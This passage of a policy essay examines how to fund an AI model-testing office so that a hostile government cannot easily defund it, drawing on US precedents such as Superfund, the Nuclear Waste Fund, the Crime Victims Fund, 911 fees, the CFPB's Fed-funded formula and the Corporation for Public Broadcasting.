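The usual objection to levies is the risk of *capture*, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. Critics argue that an agency that depends on the industry's money will avoid upsetting it.

Drug fees give this objection some support. Every five years the FDA negotiates with the companies over what it will do with their money. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the industry's representatives questioned why spending on fee-funded payroll had gone up in a year of layoffs. The review deadlines that came with the fees may also have made some approvals less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding holds,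 it is evidence that the companies paying the fees influenced how fast the agency worked, not that they could buy an approval. A company owes the application fee whatever the FDA decides.

New York's record with crypto firms suggests that the department was not afraid to penalize the firms that pay its fees. It asked for comments on its fee formula and then adopted the formula unchanged. Asrow, describing her own work, told legislators that over her four years in charge of crypto supervision the department tripled the team and collected more than $200 million through enforcement actions, though part of that period came before the first bills.

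The difference may be how often the payers get to bargain. The FDA's authority to charge fees expires every five years, which gives the industry a regular chance to ask for something, whereas New York's levy has no expiry date.

Capture is more likely with AI in one respect, because so few developers pay. In the example above, A supplies 60% of the office's budget and can afford a long lawsuit. But public funding doesn't prevent capture. The Commerce Department made the US centre the industry's main point of contact in government when the industry was paying it no levy. A hostile government can also use the risk of capture as a reason to cut the fees, and then never replace the money.

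Drug companies have defended their fees because they can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, and they want enough reviewers to review it quickly. AI developers need no such approval under the RAISE Act, so they have less reason to defend DIGIT.

### Pooled funds and token taxes

The RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but lets them choose the evaluators. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. A *pooled assessment fund* would remove that reason. Developers would pay into one fund by formula, and an independent body would choose the evaluators, assign them to models and pay them. A developer could not drop an evaluator over an embarrassing finding, and the amount the developer paid would not depend on the results.

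The weak point is the body that assigns the work. If a hostile government could replace that body's leaders (route 7), it could have every contract given to undemanding evaluators while developers kept paying. The fee that funds the American audit regulator has the same problem.

Proposals to tax AI use usually involve much larger sums. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" of about 3% of the revenue from model use. A *token* is the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. The government would redistribute the money to people whose jobs AI had disrupted. On the $50 billion in the example, the tax would raise $1.5 billion a year, or 75 times the cost of the office.

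A tax could be a percentage of sales, as Amodei suggested, or a fixed amount per million tokens. A fixed amount would take a larger share of sales as prices fall, and a developer could reduce it by changing how its software splits text into tokens. Either version would miss people who run a freely downloadable model on their own machines. A tax on computing power would reach some of them if the government collected it when chips are sold or rented.

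Chip sellers and cloud companies would collect a tax on computing power and pass it to the government, much as shops do with sales tax. But the same chips run weather forecasts and render films, so the tax would also fall on work unrelated to frontier AI.

The size of these taxes is a drawback for an oversight office. Unless the legislature set the revenue aside, for instance in a trust fund, it would go into the general budget, where the office would have to compete for it with every other programme. A hostile government could also close the office and keep collecting a token tax, which New York can't do with its levy because the levy exists only to pay for the office.

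## Trust funds fed by earmarked taxes

A 3% token tax would raise far more than an oversight office could spend, so the legislature would have to decide where the rest went. American legislators often use a *trust fund*, a government account that by law receives a specific tax or fee and can be used only for specific purposes. Budget specialists call this *earmarking* the tax.

The Congressional Research Service describes a federal trust fund as an accounting mechanism. In a private trust, by contrast, trustees hold and invest assets for the beneficiaries, as the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *What Are Federal Trust Funds* explains. When drivers pay fuel tax, the cash goes into the Treasury's general account along with income tax, and the government spends it. The Treasury credits the highway fund with the same amount, mostly as government bonds. When the highway programme needs the money,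 the Treasury cancels some of the bonds and raises the cash from current taxes or new borrowing. Davis, of the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, told a House subcommittee that this arrangement is "a visibility exercise, not a fiduciary relationship". Congress can change the tax, the purposes or the balance by passing a law.

The balance follows a simple equation:

next year's balance = this year's balance + receipts + interest − spending

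The fund that pays for much of US air traffic control and airport building started fiscal 2024 with about $18.08 billion. According to the Treasury Department's *Airport and Airway Trust Fund* (2025), it took in $18.82 billion, plus $0.09 billion in other collections, and spent $18.85 billion. It ended the year with $18.14 billion.

In many trust funds, an agency needs an annual appropriation to spend the tax revenue. Suppose a fund for AI testing receives $100 million a year and Congress caps its spending at $60 million. At 4% interest, the unspent $40 million a year grows to about $217 million after five years and $480 million after ten. A committee looking for $200 million could then cancel that much of the balance without cutting that year's testing, so the cancellation would cause little immediate protest.

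### The tax lapses: Superfund

Superfund is the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. Congress started it in 1980 with taxes on petroleum and chemicals and later added a tax on corporate income. All three expired on 31 December 1995. The Republican-led Congress could end them without a repeal by declining to renew them (route 2).

The fund's balance helped cover the lost tax revenue for almost eight years. The old tax receipts ran out by the end of fiscal 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Tax Legislation in the 117th Congress* (2021). After that, general taxpayers covered most of the programme's cost of roughly $1.2 billion a year, and the rest came from fines, interest and money the government recovered from polluters. The programme survived, but *For 25 Years, Taxpayers Picked Up Polluters’ Superfund Bill*, by the toxic-waste campaign group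 CHEJ, describes dwindling funds and a long backlog of sites.

Congress repealed the dormant corporate tax in 2014 but left the chemical and petroleum taxes in the tax code, which probably made them easier to revive. The infrastructure law of November 2021 brought back the chemical taxes at double the old rates, raising the tax on chlorine, for instance, from $2.70 to $5.40 a ton. Companies started paying in July 2022, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2025), which runs Superfund. A second law revived the petroleum tax. The chemical and petroleum taxes together raised $1.44 billion in fiscal 2023 (GAO 2025). The oil spill fund had a similar gap when its tax lapsed from 1994 to 2006 (Congressional Research Service, *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*).

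Superfund soon had the opposite problem, a growing balance of uncommitted money. E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall* reported that the revived taxes were raising less than officials had estimated, yet the White House expected the fund's uncommitted balance to grow from $5.5 billion to $6 billion in fiscal 2025. Susan Bodine, who ran the EPA's waste office under President George W. Bush, warned that the agency could face "the wrath of Congress" for not spending it.

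### Nobody spends the money: the Nuclear Waste Fund

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 charged nuclear utilities a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour they sold. In return, the Energy Department signed contracts promising to start taking their used fuel by 31 January 1998. It missed the deadline and has still not taken the fuel.

The fee raised about $750 million a year, mostly from electricity customers. The department needed an annual appropriation to spend the money, so waste disposal had to compete with other programmes for funding. The fee reduced the federal deficit whether or not the department spent the money, so Congress had little reason to hurry. In 2010 the Obama administration gave up on the planned disposal site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and Congress stopped funding the project soon afterwards. The utilities still had to pay, and the balance reached about $30 billion.

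Utilities and state regulators went to court. The Act required the energy secretary to check each year whether the fee matched the cost of disposal, which he could hardly estimate without a site. His assessment put the fund's final balance between a $2 trillion deficit and a $4.9 trillion surplus. In November 2013 a federal appeals court in Washington ordered him to propose a fee of zero to Congress, and the charge stopped in May 2014.

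The earmark secured the Nuclear Waste Fund's balance, which has since grown past $40 billion and which no Congress has spent on anything else. The fund also paid for years of study at Yucca Mountain. But the contracts gave utilities stronger protection than the fund did, because utilities could sue over the government's missed deadline for taking their waste. The government has paid them more than $10 billion in damages from a general account for legal judgments.

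An AI fund could end the same way. If a hostile government stopped testing but kept collecting the tax, the developers paying it would be the ones with a financial reason to sue. A win would end the tax without restarting the tests.

### A cap holds spending down: the Crime Victims Fund

The Crime Victims Fund, which Congress created in 1984 to support victims' services, receives the fines that federal criminals pay, so it is an earmark of penalties rather than of a tax. For about fifteen years, the government gave out each year's deposits the following year. Starting in fiscal 2000, Congress capped how much the government could commit each year. The Office for Victims of Crime, which runs the fund, says the aim was stability. Deposits vary widely from year to year because one large corporate fine can exceed a normal year's total.

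But Congress kept the cap between $590 million and $745 million from 2007 to 2014, when receipts were usually well above $1 billion. The balance rose from $1.8 billion in 2007 to $12.1 billion in 2015. The table uses receipts from the Office for Victims of Crime's *FY 2007–2026 Crime Victims Fund Annual Receipts* (2026), and balances and caps that the office published in 2025.

| Billions of dollars | Balance at start | Receipts | Cap | Balance at end |
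|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2014 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 11.8 |
| Fiscal 2015 | 11.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| Fiscal 2016 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| Fiscal 2017 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 13.1 |
| Fiscal 2018 | 13.1 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 9.2 |

The equation works in every row except 2016, when the fund should have ended with about $10.6 billion. Congress cancelled the missing $1.5 billion in the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015, a broad deal on spending limits.

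Congress can also use the balance without removing it. When a cap holds money back, the official scorekeepers count that money as a saving in that year's appropriations bill, which leaves room to spend more on other programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for CJS* (2026) lists the cap among the "scorekeeping adjustments". Because the money stays in the fund, Congress can count it again the next year. A 2025 Senate bill would ban the practice.

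The savings eventually reached victims. From 2018 to 2022 the fund took in only $3.0 billion, while Congress let the office commit $15.0 billion. But payments to victims' services fluctuated widely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fluctuating Balance of the Crime Victims Fund* (2025), California's main grant rose from $51.8 million in 2014 to $396.6 million in 2018, then fell to $87.1 million in 2024. Some states passed the cuts on to the organisations that help victims. A 2021 law added money from settlements in which companies avoid prosecution, and receipts recovered to $3.2 billion in 2025.

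The office warns that the Justice Department could move some of that money, the deposits from cases against British American Tobacco and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, into other accounts, such as a fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism. In June 2025 a court ordered the transfer of a $112 million deposit to a Treasury fund. A fund that relied on fines against AI developers would likewise have irregular income, and officials would have some say over which account received the fines.

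### The money goes elsewhere: public health and 911 fees

The Prevention and Public Health Fund had a permanent appropriation but no dedicated tax. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set its funding at $15 billion over ten years, with the annual amount rising to $2 billion from fiscal 2015. House Republicans voted to repeal the fund in 2011, but the repeal did not become law. In 2012 Congress cut $6.25 billion from its future funding, mainly to offset the cost of avoiding a cut in doctors' Medicare fees. President Obama, who had signed the fund into law, also signed the cut. In 2013 his administration spent $454 million, nearly half of that year's money, on enrolling people in the new health insurance marketplaces. A 2016 law on medical research cut another $3.5 billion.

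From 2012 to 2020 the fund still paid out between $800 million and $1 billion a year, most of it to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its supporters in government did it more damage than the attempted repeal, because they needed money for something they cared about more. A fund's designers therefore have to consider threats from friendly governments as well as hostile ones.

States have done something similar with the monthly fees that phone customers pay for 911, the US emergency number. The Federal Communications Commission has reported each year since 2009 on where the money goes. The FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024) found that three states had diverted $215.7 million of the $4.03 billion that states and territories collected in 2023, or 5.35%. States diverted more in some earlier years, including almost $285 million in 2017 (FCC, 2019), but most states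 spent the fees as promised.

Calling an account a trust fund can do little to protect its money, as New Jersey's 911 fees show. The state put $131.2 million in fees into its "9-1-1 System and Emergency Response Trust Fund", but the FCC could link only $24.7 million of this to 911 services. The rest went to the state police, the National Guard and rural policing, which state law also lets the fund pay for. New York law sends 50 cents of each $1.20 monthly surcharge to the general budget instead of a fund. That came to $1.3 billion of the $3.1 billion collected over fifteen years, according to the Empire Center's *The 411 on New York's 911 Skim*. The law tied only $10 million a year to 911 call centres.

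Both states deny diverting anything, because they regard the fees as general public safety charges. The FCC disagrees, but its main sanction, the loss of federal 911 grants, is weak. Those grants totalled $109 million for the whole country in 2019. New York took more than $100 million from its own surcharge in a single year, so it gained far more than it could have lost.

Since October 2019, Rhode Island has put all its 911 revenue into a restricted account that is the 911 agency's only source of income, and the FCC no longer lists it as a state that diverts 911 fees.

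### Costs outgrow the tax: the Highway Trust Fund

The Highway Trust Fund, which Congress set up in 1956, pays for roads and public transport mainly out of fuel taxes. Over its first fifty years, drivers and truckers paid $676 billion in taxes. That was $7 billion less than the fund spent, and interest more than covered the difference, according to Davis.

The federal fuel tax is a fixed number of cents per gallon, and Congress has not raised it since 1993. Inflation has eroded its value, cars use less fuel per mile, and electric cars pay none. American Infrastructure's *How to Refuel the Highway Trust Fund* puts the gap between highway spending and revenue at about $17 billion in 2026. Congress has covered the shortfalls since 2008 with more than $275 billion from the general budget. The 2021 infrastructure law transferred $118 billion of that, according to the Congressional Research Service's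 *Funding and Financing Highways and Public Transportation*. The Eno Center for Transportation's *CBO Says House Surface Bill Needs $150B GF Transfer Through 2031* (2026) reports that a House bill from May 2026 would need another $150 billion by September 2031.

The Eno Center for Transportation's *The Last Exit* (2026) calculates that an annual fee of $120 per vehicle would close the gap, and that a charge of 2.4 cents a mile could replace all the current taxes. The House bill would introduce fees on electric and plug-in hybrid cars, but according to the Congressional Budget Office (2026), it doesn't require the government to put the money in the Highway Trust Fund.

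The Highway Trust Fund has received more money than its earmarked taxes could provide. Under current law it cannot run a negative balance, so Congress must either add money or let spending fall, and for eighteen years it has added money. But highways now depend partly on the general budget, which the earmark was supposed to prevent.

### When does the promise bind?

Congress repeatedly rescued highway funding but left Superfund without its taxes for more than 26 years. The political scientist Eric Patashnik's *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000) offers a possible explanation. He argues that politicians create trust funds mainly to reduce political uncertainty and to bind governments far in the future. The funds have made later politicians honour long-term commitments, but they have not set aside the real resources to pay for them. He concludes that they work best when they harness, rather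 than override, "the natural incentives of officeholders".

Every member of Congress has roads, construction firms and a state transport department at home, so each has a reason to keep highway money coming. Superfund's beneficiaries lived near particular waste sites, while the oil and chemical companies that paid the taxes stood to gain if the taxes ended. AI testing looks more like Superfund, because a few developers would pay and the benefits would be spread thinly over people who might never hear of the fund.

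Trust funds also give the people who pay into them a moral argument, because they can accuse the government of breaking a promise they paid for. Drivers can make that argument about roads, but developers would be the ones paying into an AI fund, and they might prefer a refund to more testing.

Public support for a trust fund doesn't guarantee that Congress will create one. President Carter asked for a tax on oil companies' windfall profits and a trust fund to spend the money on energy. *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000) reports that a Harris poll found 85% of people in favour, but in 1980 Congress passed the tax and rejected the fund. A token tax could easily end the same way, since legislators can raise the revenue without accepting a trust fund's limits on how they spend it.

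### Does an earmark add any money?

Economists often object that money is *fungible*, meaning that one dollar can replace another. If Congress gives a programme $100 million from a new tax and cuts its ordinary funding by $100 million, the programme has gained nothing. The amount added is:

extra money = earmarked receipts − cut in ordinary funding

About 52 cents of each dollar from the revived Superfund taxes replaced existing funding. The programme's ordinary appropriation fell from about $1.28 billion in fiscal 2023 to about $0.54 billion in 2024, when the $1.44 billion from the taxes became available. Congress might have cut the appropriation anyway, since the 2021 infrastructure law had given the programme an extra $3.5 billion, so the taxes may have displaced less than this suggests. In New Jersey, much more of the fees that went to the state police probably replaced existing funding,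 because the state says it uses the money to "offset a portion of the cost" of programmes it was already running.

The objection is weaker for AI safety because there is so little ordinary funding to displace. The Institute for Progress estimated that doing everything in the AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. If an earmark raised that much for the US centre, Congress could take back the centre's existing $10 million and still leave it $74 million better off. If Congress also cancelled all of NIST's other AI work, for a total cut of $56 million, the net gain would be $28 million. But the earmark could also displace future growth, because a Congress with a new AI tax might see no reason to provide the increase that the administration has requested for the centre.

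A funding floor can limit displacement, in the safer version that holds the earmarked money in reserve until the ordinary funding returns.

### Drafting against each failure

| Failure | Wording that would help | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The tax lapses | No expiry date on the tax | Repeal it, possibly by simple majority through reconciliation |
| The money sits unspent | Permission to spend receipts without a yearly vote | Cut staff or appoint a head who won't spend |
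| A cap holds spending down | A formula for yearly spending, and a ban on counting the balance as a saving | Override the formula in an appropriations act |
| The money goes elsewhere | A short list of purposes and a separate account | Amend the list, or cut other funding by the same amount |
| Costs outgrow the tax | A rate that officials reset each year to match costs | Shrink the programme and so the tax |

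Congress revived Superfund's lapsed taxes on different terms. The chemical taxes expire at the end of 2031, but the petroleum tax has no end date, so its opponents would have to pass a law to stop it.

The victims' grants could have been much steadier if Congress had set each year's cap at the average of the previous ten years' receipts. That cap would have been about $2.6 billion in 2018 and $1.8 billion in 2026, while the actual cap fell from $4.4 billion in 2018 to $1.4 billion in 2024. A three-year average would not have been steady enough, because it would have fallen from $2.5 billion to under $0.5 billion once the huge receipts of 2017 dropped out.

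A trust fund's purposes should be narrow enough for a judge to apply, so that the money isn't diverted. "Testing advanced AI models and publishing the results" would be better than "AI research, standards and safety", which could cover almost anything in a technology department's budget. The FCC's rules for fees with several purposes are a useful model because they require a state to dedicate a fixed amount or percentage to 911 and keep that money separate from the rest.

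If the law suspends the tax when the fund's balance grows too large, a hostile government could end the tax by refusing to spend the money. The Nuclear Waste Fund lost its fee in a similar way after the government abandoned Yucca Mountain. A suspension rule would stop a legislature from hoarding the money, but sending the excess to universities or independent laboratories by a fixed formula would be safer.

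An AI safety fund is more likely to collect too much than too little. With $50 billion in revenue to tax, the $84 million programme needs a rate of 0.17%, about an eighteenth of the 3% Amodei suggested. At 3%, the fund would build up a surplus of more than $1.4 billion in its first year. Setting the rate to match costs would remove most of that temptation, but it would also remove the kind of reserve that kept Superfund going for almost eight years after its taxes expired. A reasonable compromise would be to let the balance build up to about one year's spending.

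## Funding that needs no yearly vote

A trust fund holding a year's money is little use to an agency that needs Congress's permission every year to spend it. Congress can remove the need for yearly permission with a permanent appropriation. Some permanent appropriations set a sum for each year, as the Prevention and Public Health Fund did. Others cover whatever a purpose costs, like the account for legal judgments, which pays the damages owed to the nuclear utilities.

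Congress gives up less control with an advance appropriation, because it still has to vote on the money, only earlier. Veterans' hospitals get most of their medical funding a year early, which helped them stay open when much of the government shut down in 2013.

A few agencies are further removed from the yearly budget process. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, is funded mainly by interest on the bonds it owns. According to the White House's *Financing Vehicles and the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve* (2026), the president does not review the budget of the Fed's governing board. In 2010 Congress let the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw on the Fed's money too, and the Bureau has since become the best test of whether funding outside the yearly budget can survive a hostile government.

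### The CFPB's formula

The agency is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices how banks, lenders and debt collectors treat their customers. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the U.S. Code's *Funding; penalties and fines*, the Fed "shall transfer" to the bureau each quarter the amount that the bureau's director considers "reasonably necessary" for its work, up to a yearly cap:

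yearly transfer = the smaller of the amount the director considers necessary and the cap

cap = set percentage × the Fed's operating expenses in 2009 × later growth in state and local government pay

From fiscal 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could draw up to 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses each year, adjusted for inflation, and by 2024 the cap had reached $785.4 million. The money never expires. The appropriations committees may not review it, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) does not apportion it. The bureau's director also does not need the OMB director's consent for the bureau's financial plans.

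On 7 February 2025 President Trump made Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office (OMB), acting head of the bureau. The law kept OMB from controlling the bureau's money but did not bar one person from running both.

### The Supreme Court's approval

Payday lenders' trade associations had already tried to end the arrangement in court. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through "appropriations made by law", and they argued that a standing right to draw on the Fed did not qualify. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and authorise spending for stated purposes. He pointed out that early Congresses had let the customs service and the post office fund themselves from the money they collected. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent,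 thought the scheme let an agency escape Congress's control.

Congress could probably fund an AI testing body without a yearly vote if the law named a source and a purpose for the money. Justice Alito's complaint is still a fair political objection, because a body that never has to ask for money can also do a bad job for longer.

### From 12% to 6.5%

The formula lasted until July 2025, when Republicans used reconciliation to cut the percentage. The Senate Banking Committee's first draft had set it at zero. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that this broke the Byrd rule, which bars provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to a policy change. The committee then proposed 6.5%, which became law with no Democratic votes. The same law repealed a climate fund.

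The new cap came to $445 million, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026). At 12% it would have been about $822 million. In the 13 months from January 2025 through January 2026, the bureau spent $483.9 million on salaries and benefits, or about $447 million a year. Payroll alone would have used up the whole cap, so even a director who supported the bureau would have had to shrink it.

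### Did the Fed have any "earnings"?

Next, Vought stopped asking for money. Under Dodd-Frank, the transfers come from the Fed's "combined earnings", and since September 2022 the Fed had been paying out more in interest than it took in. In an opinion dated 7 November 2025, the Justice Department (2025) told him that "earnings" means profits, so there was nothing to draw on, and that he should report the shortfall to Congress and the president. The government then warned the courts that the bureau would run out of money in early 2026.

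This reading has some basis, since people often use "earnings" to mean profits, especially for companies. If the word means everything the Fed takes in, it hardly limits the bureau. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by lawyers for the financial industry, argues that the broad reading also creates a constitutional problem, and that past practice by the Fed and the bureau can't override the statute. It cites a 2024 Supreme Court decision telling courts not to defer to agencies about what laws mean. The blog takes no position on whether closing the bureau would be good policy.

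The statute's other clauses don't help the government much, though. Dodd-Frank lets the director tell Congress that the bureau needs more money, but the report has to cover how far its needs exceed the *cap*. That suggests Congress was worried about an expensive bureau and wasn't thinking about a Fed without profits. The argument against deferring to the bureau's old view also applies to the Justice Department's new one.

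Three federal judges have rejected the theory. The first was Amy Berman Jackson in Washington, who was already hearing a case brought by the bureau's staff union and had ordered the bureau to keep operating. On 30 December 2025 she held that refusing to ask for money was a way of shutting the bureau down and so violated her order. She reasoned that Congress writes "net earnings" when it means what is left after expenses, and that it left out "net" here. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025), she also noted that the Fed had kept paying the bureau despite its own losses, and that the bureau had taken the opposite view in 2024.

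Ten days later Vought requested $145 million for January to March, adding that he disagreed with the ruling. The bureau did not appeal.

Jackson's ruling depended on an order that an appeals court could still lift. In March 2026 Judge Edward Davila in California went further, ruling for three non-profit groups that the bureau's director has no authority to decide what the Fed's earnings are. He ordered the bureau to keep requesting funds, with no end date (Consumer Finance Monitor). On 25 September a federal court in Oregon ruled for a coalition of states, finding that the refusal to request funds was unlawful and violated the constitutional separation of powers, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit*. The government can still appeal the Oregon ruling.

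The orders do not guarantee adequate funding, however. Davila told the bureau to request "the amount determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary", so a director who thinks very little is necessary could request very little. The states or non-profits would then have to argue in court about how much consumer protection the law requires. Low requests have sometimes been reasonable. In 2018 Mick Mulvaney, an earlier acting director, requested nothing for one quarter because the bureau had enough in reserve.

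### What the money bought

The CFPB's money kept arriving, but its work mostly stopped. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a report by the inspector general for both the Federal Reserve and the bureau, describes three stop-work orders that the bureau's acting heads issued between 3 and 10 February 2025, each broader than the last. In one two-week pay period that month, staff recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to about 1,447 full-time employees being on leave for the whole period.

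In April the bureau sent dismissal notices to more than 1,400 people, about 87% of its workforce, and the court suspended the notices the next day. An appeals panel sided with the government in August, but the full appeals court threw out that ruling in December. In March 2026 the bureau proposed dismissing 618 people. In June the appeals court refused to let those dismissals start and sent the case back to Jackson (Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026)). The two sides have since agreed to pause most of the case until the Senate confirms a new director or, failing that, until 4 January 2027.

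According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, 679 employees retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026. That is almost 40% of the staff, and more than the 618 whose dismissal the courts had blocked. The table combines figures from GAO and the inspector general; I calculated the staff totals from GAO's percentages.

| | Before | After |
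|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 1,720 (January 2025) | about 1,040 (July 2026) |
| Examinations of companies | 200 completed in 2024 | 64 on the calendar for 2026 |
| New enforcement cases | 8 to 56 a year | 1 under the new priorities |
| Staff travel, per month | about $500,000 | about $2,500 (March to September 2025) |

The bureau also closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Its leaders say that they are reducing the burden on companies and respecting the limits of the law, and that many of the old cases were "agency overreach". Whether or not these cuts were justified, the bureau spent $549.6 million in thirteen months, and for part of that time it was paying people to stay at home.

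Work resumed much faster where Dodd-Frank set a specific requirement, which matters for anyone drafting a similar law. The Act requires the bureau to run a unit for consumer complaints. The bureau told the contractor for its complaints call centre that it would end the contract, then reversed the decision the next day. In early March 2025 the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, told staff they should be doing whatever the law required, and complaint handling resumed with a backlog of about 16,400 complaints. Examinations took longer. The Act tells the bureau to supervise large banks but sets no minimum number of examinations, and the first new ones were not due to start until May 2026. Paoletta has been acting director since August (Berry (2026), in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*).

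### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting was a private non-profit that Congress set up in 1967 to pass federal money to public radio and television stations. After President Nixon vetoed a two-year funding bill for it in 1972, its supporters looked for a way to protect programming from presidents and yearly budget fights. From the mid-1970s, Congress appropriated its money two years ahead, so stations could plan and a president who disliked a documentary could do little about the current year's grants.

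This worked for about half a century, despite repeated proposals to end the funding. Congress took back part of the advance money in 1995, but the corporation kept operating.

In June 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel the whole advance, $535 million for each of fiscal years 2026 and 2027, in a rescission package (route 3). The package needed only a simple majority in the Senate, which passed it 51 to 48. The House agreed 216 to 213. On 1 August, about a week after Trump signed the bill, the corporation announced that it would wind down. Most of its jobs ended on 30 September, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it.

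Both agencies faced the same president and Congress in the same summer. The bureau lost almost half of its maximum funding and then most of its activity, but unlike the corporation it still exists, and a later government could rebuild it without a new law. One difference is that Vought's refusal to request money left the bureau's funding law in place for judges to enforce. The rescission changed the law itself, so no lawsuit could restore the corporation's $1.07 billion.

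Advance funding even made the corporation a slightly easier target, because one vote could remove two years' money. It protects an agency against a late budget and against a president acting alone, but much less against a president with a majority in Congress.

### Deadlock or a simple majority

| | If Congress does nothing | Senate votes needed to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Lapses at the end of the year | Usually 60, or a simple majority if the president proposes a rescission |
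| Advance appropriation | Continues for the years already voted, then lapses | The same |
| Permanent appropriation | Continues | Simple majority, through reconciliation |

Fiscal 2026 complicates the usual advice to protect a programme with permanent funding. A bill that needed Democratic votes in the Senate spared the science agencies' annual funding from most of the president's proposed cuts. Another bill, which needed no Democratic votes, cut the cap on the bureau's permanent funding by 46%. The comparison isn't clean, because Republicans also disliked the bureau far more than they disliked the science agencies, but the voting rules clearly helped the agencies and hurt the bureau.

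The 2025 rescission has weakened the protection that annual funding gets from the 60-vote rule. If the minority party supplies votes for a spending bill and the majority then cancels the parts it dislikes by simple majority, the minority has less reason to agree to the next bill. That could also make annual funding more vulnerable to deadlock.

A party that holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress can cut permanent funding, and one party had that control for about 14 of the 34 years from 1993 to 2026. Democrats had it in 2010, when they created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and Republicans gained it in 2017 and again in 2025. But a hostile majority must also be willing to use time and political capital on the cut. Republicans left the bureau's funding formula alone in 2017 and 2018, though they had the votes to try to change it.

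An AI testing body could hedge by combining permanent and annual funding. Suppose Congress gave the US centre a permanent $26 million a year, the Institute for Progress's figure for a minimal programme, and left the other $58 million of the full $84 million to annual bills. If Congress deadlocked over the annual bill, the centre would shrink to its core staff until the bill passed. If a hostile majority repealed the permanent part, the centre could still get money through the annual bill, over which the minority party has some bargaining power. The split would also keep most of the budget under yearly scrutiny, which partly answers Alito's objection.

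### Drafting the permanent part

The bureau's trouble began because it received money only after its director requested it. Dodd-Frank does not explicitly require the director to make that request, so three judges had to infer the duty from the rest of the Act. A law can state the duty, but it is simpler to require payment without a request. For example, the Treasury could have to pay the centre $6.5 million on the first day of each quarter, with the money available until spent. A hostile head (route 7) could then waste the money or leave it unspent, but could not refuse it.

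A fixed payment needs an index, but the bureau's would suit an AI safety centre badly because it follows state and local government pay, which rises slowly compared with what AI companies offer. If the payment grew by 3% a year and the salaries of the people the centre needed grew by 10%, after five years it would pay for only 72% of the original staff. An index of pay for software and research jobs would track the centre's costs better, but a budget committee would probably resist it because the payment would grow faster.

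The law should also name a funding source that doesn't depend on whether another organisation makes a profit. The phrase "combined earnings" caused no trouble while the Fed was making profits, but became the government's main argument when it wasn't. The usual phrase in American appropriations, "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated", leaves much less to argue about. Tying the centre's money to the "earnings" of AI developers would invite the same lawsuit, since some of them lose money. If a levy pays for the centre, the law should base it on "revenue" and define that term.

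The bureau could also run on its reserves until early 2026, which gave Jackson time to rule before the money ran out. A reserve of one quarter's spending, $6.5 million in this example, would give an AI body roughly as much time. If the law still made funding depend on requests from the body's head, a much larger reserve would make it easier for a hostile head to justify requesting nothing.

None of this wording would have kept the bureau's examiners at work. To do that, the law has to list tasks that a judge can check. The US centre has no such list. Congress could require it to test every model above a given amount of training computation within 90 days of release and to publish at least a summary of the results. The threshold would go out of date quickly, so the centre should be able to change it after giving public notice and reasons. But the law should set a minimum number of tests each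 year, because otherwise a hostile head could raise the threshold until no model qualified.

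## Endowments and money paid out in advance

A permanent appropriation still leaves the money in the Treasury, where a later Congress can cancel it and a hostile agency head can leave it unspent. A government that expects to lose power can instead pay the money out before it leaves office. It can create an *endowment*, a sum that an organisation invests to fund its work from the returns, or it can pay several years of grants at once. The next government would then have to recover the money from the recipient, who can challenge this in court.

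### What an endowment costs

endowment = yearly spending ÷ payout rate

The payout rate is the share of the fund that the organisation spends each year. At 4%, an organisation that spends $100 million a year needs a fund of $2.5 billion. If the investments return 7%, spending 4% leaves 3% for growth, which keeps up with inflation of 3%. At the same payout rate, the Institute for Progress's $26 million minimal programme would need a fund of $650 million, and the full $84 million programme would need $2.1 billion.

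These are large sums to ask of a legislature that gives the US centre $10 million a year. A fund that is spent down over ten years would be cheaper and would still outlast two presidential terms. If returns beat inflation by 4% a year, it would need about $811 million to pay out $100 million a year in today's prices, about a third of what a permanent endowment would need.

A permanent endowment costs less than its size suggests. A government that borrows $2.5 billion at 4% to fund one pays $100 million a year in interest, about what it would have spent on the programme anyway. But it has to find the whole $2.5 billion in one year's budget, and later governments have to keep paying the interest even if they think the programme is useless.

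### The Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund

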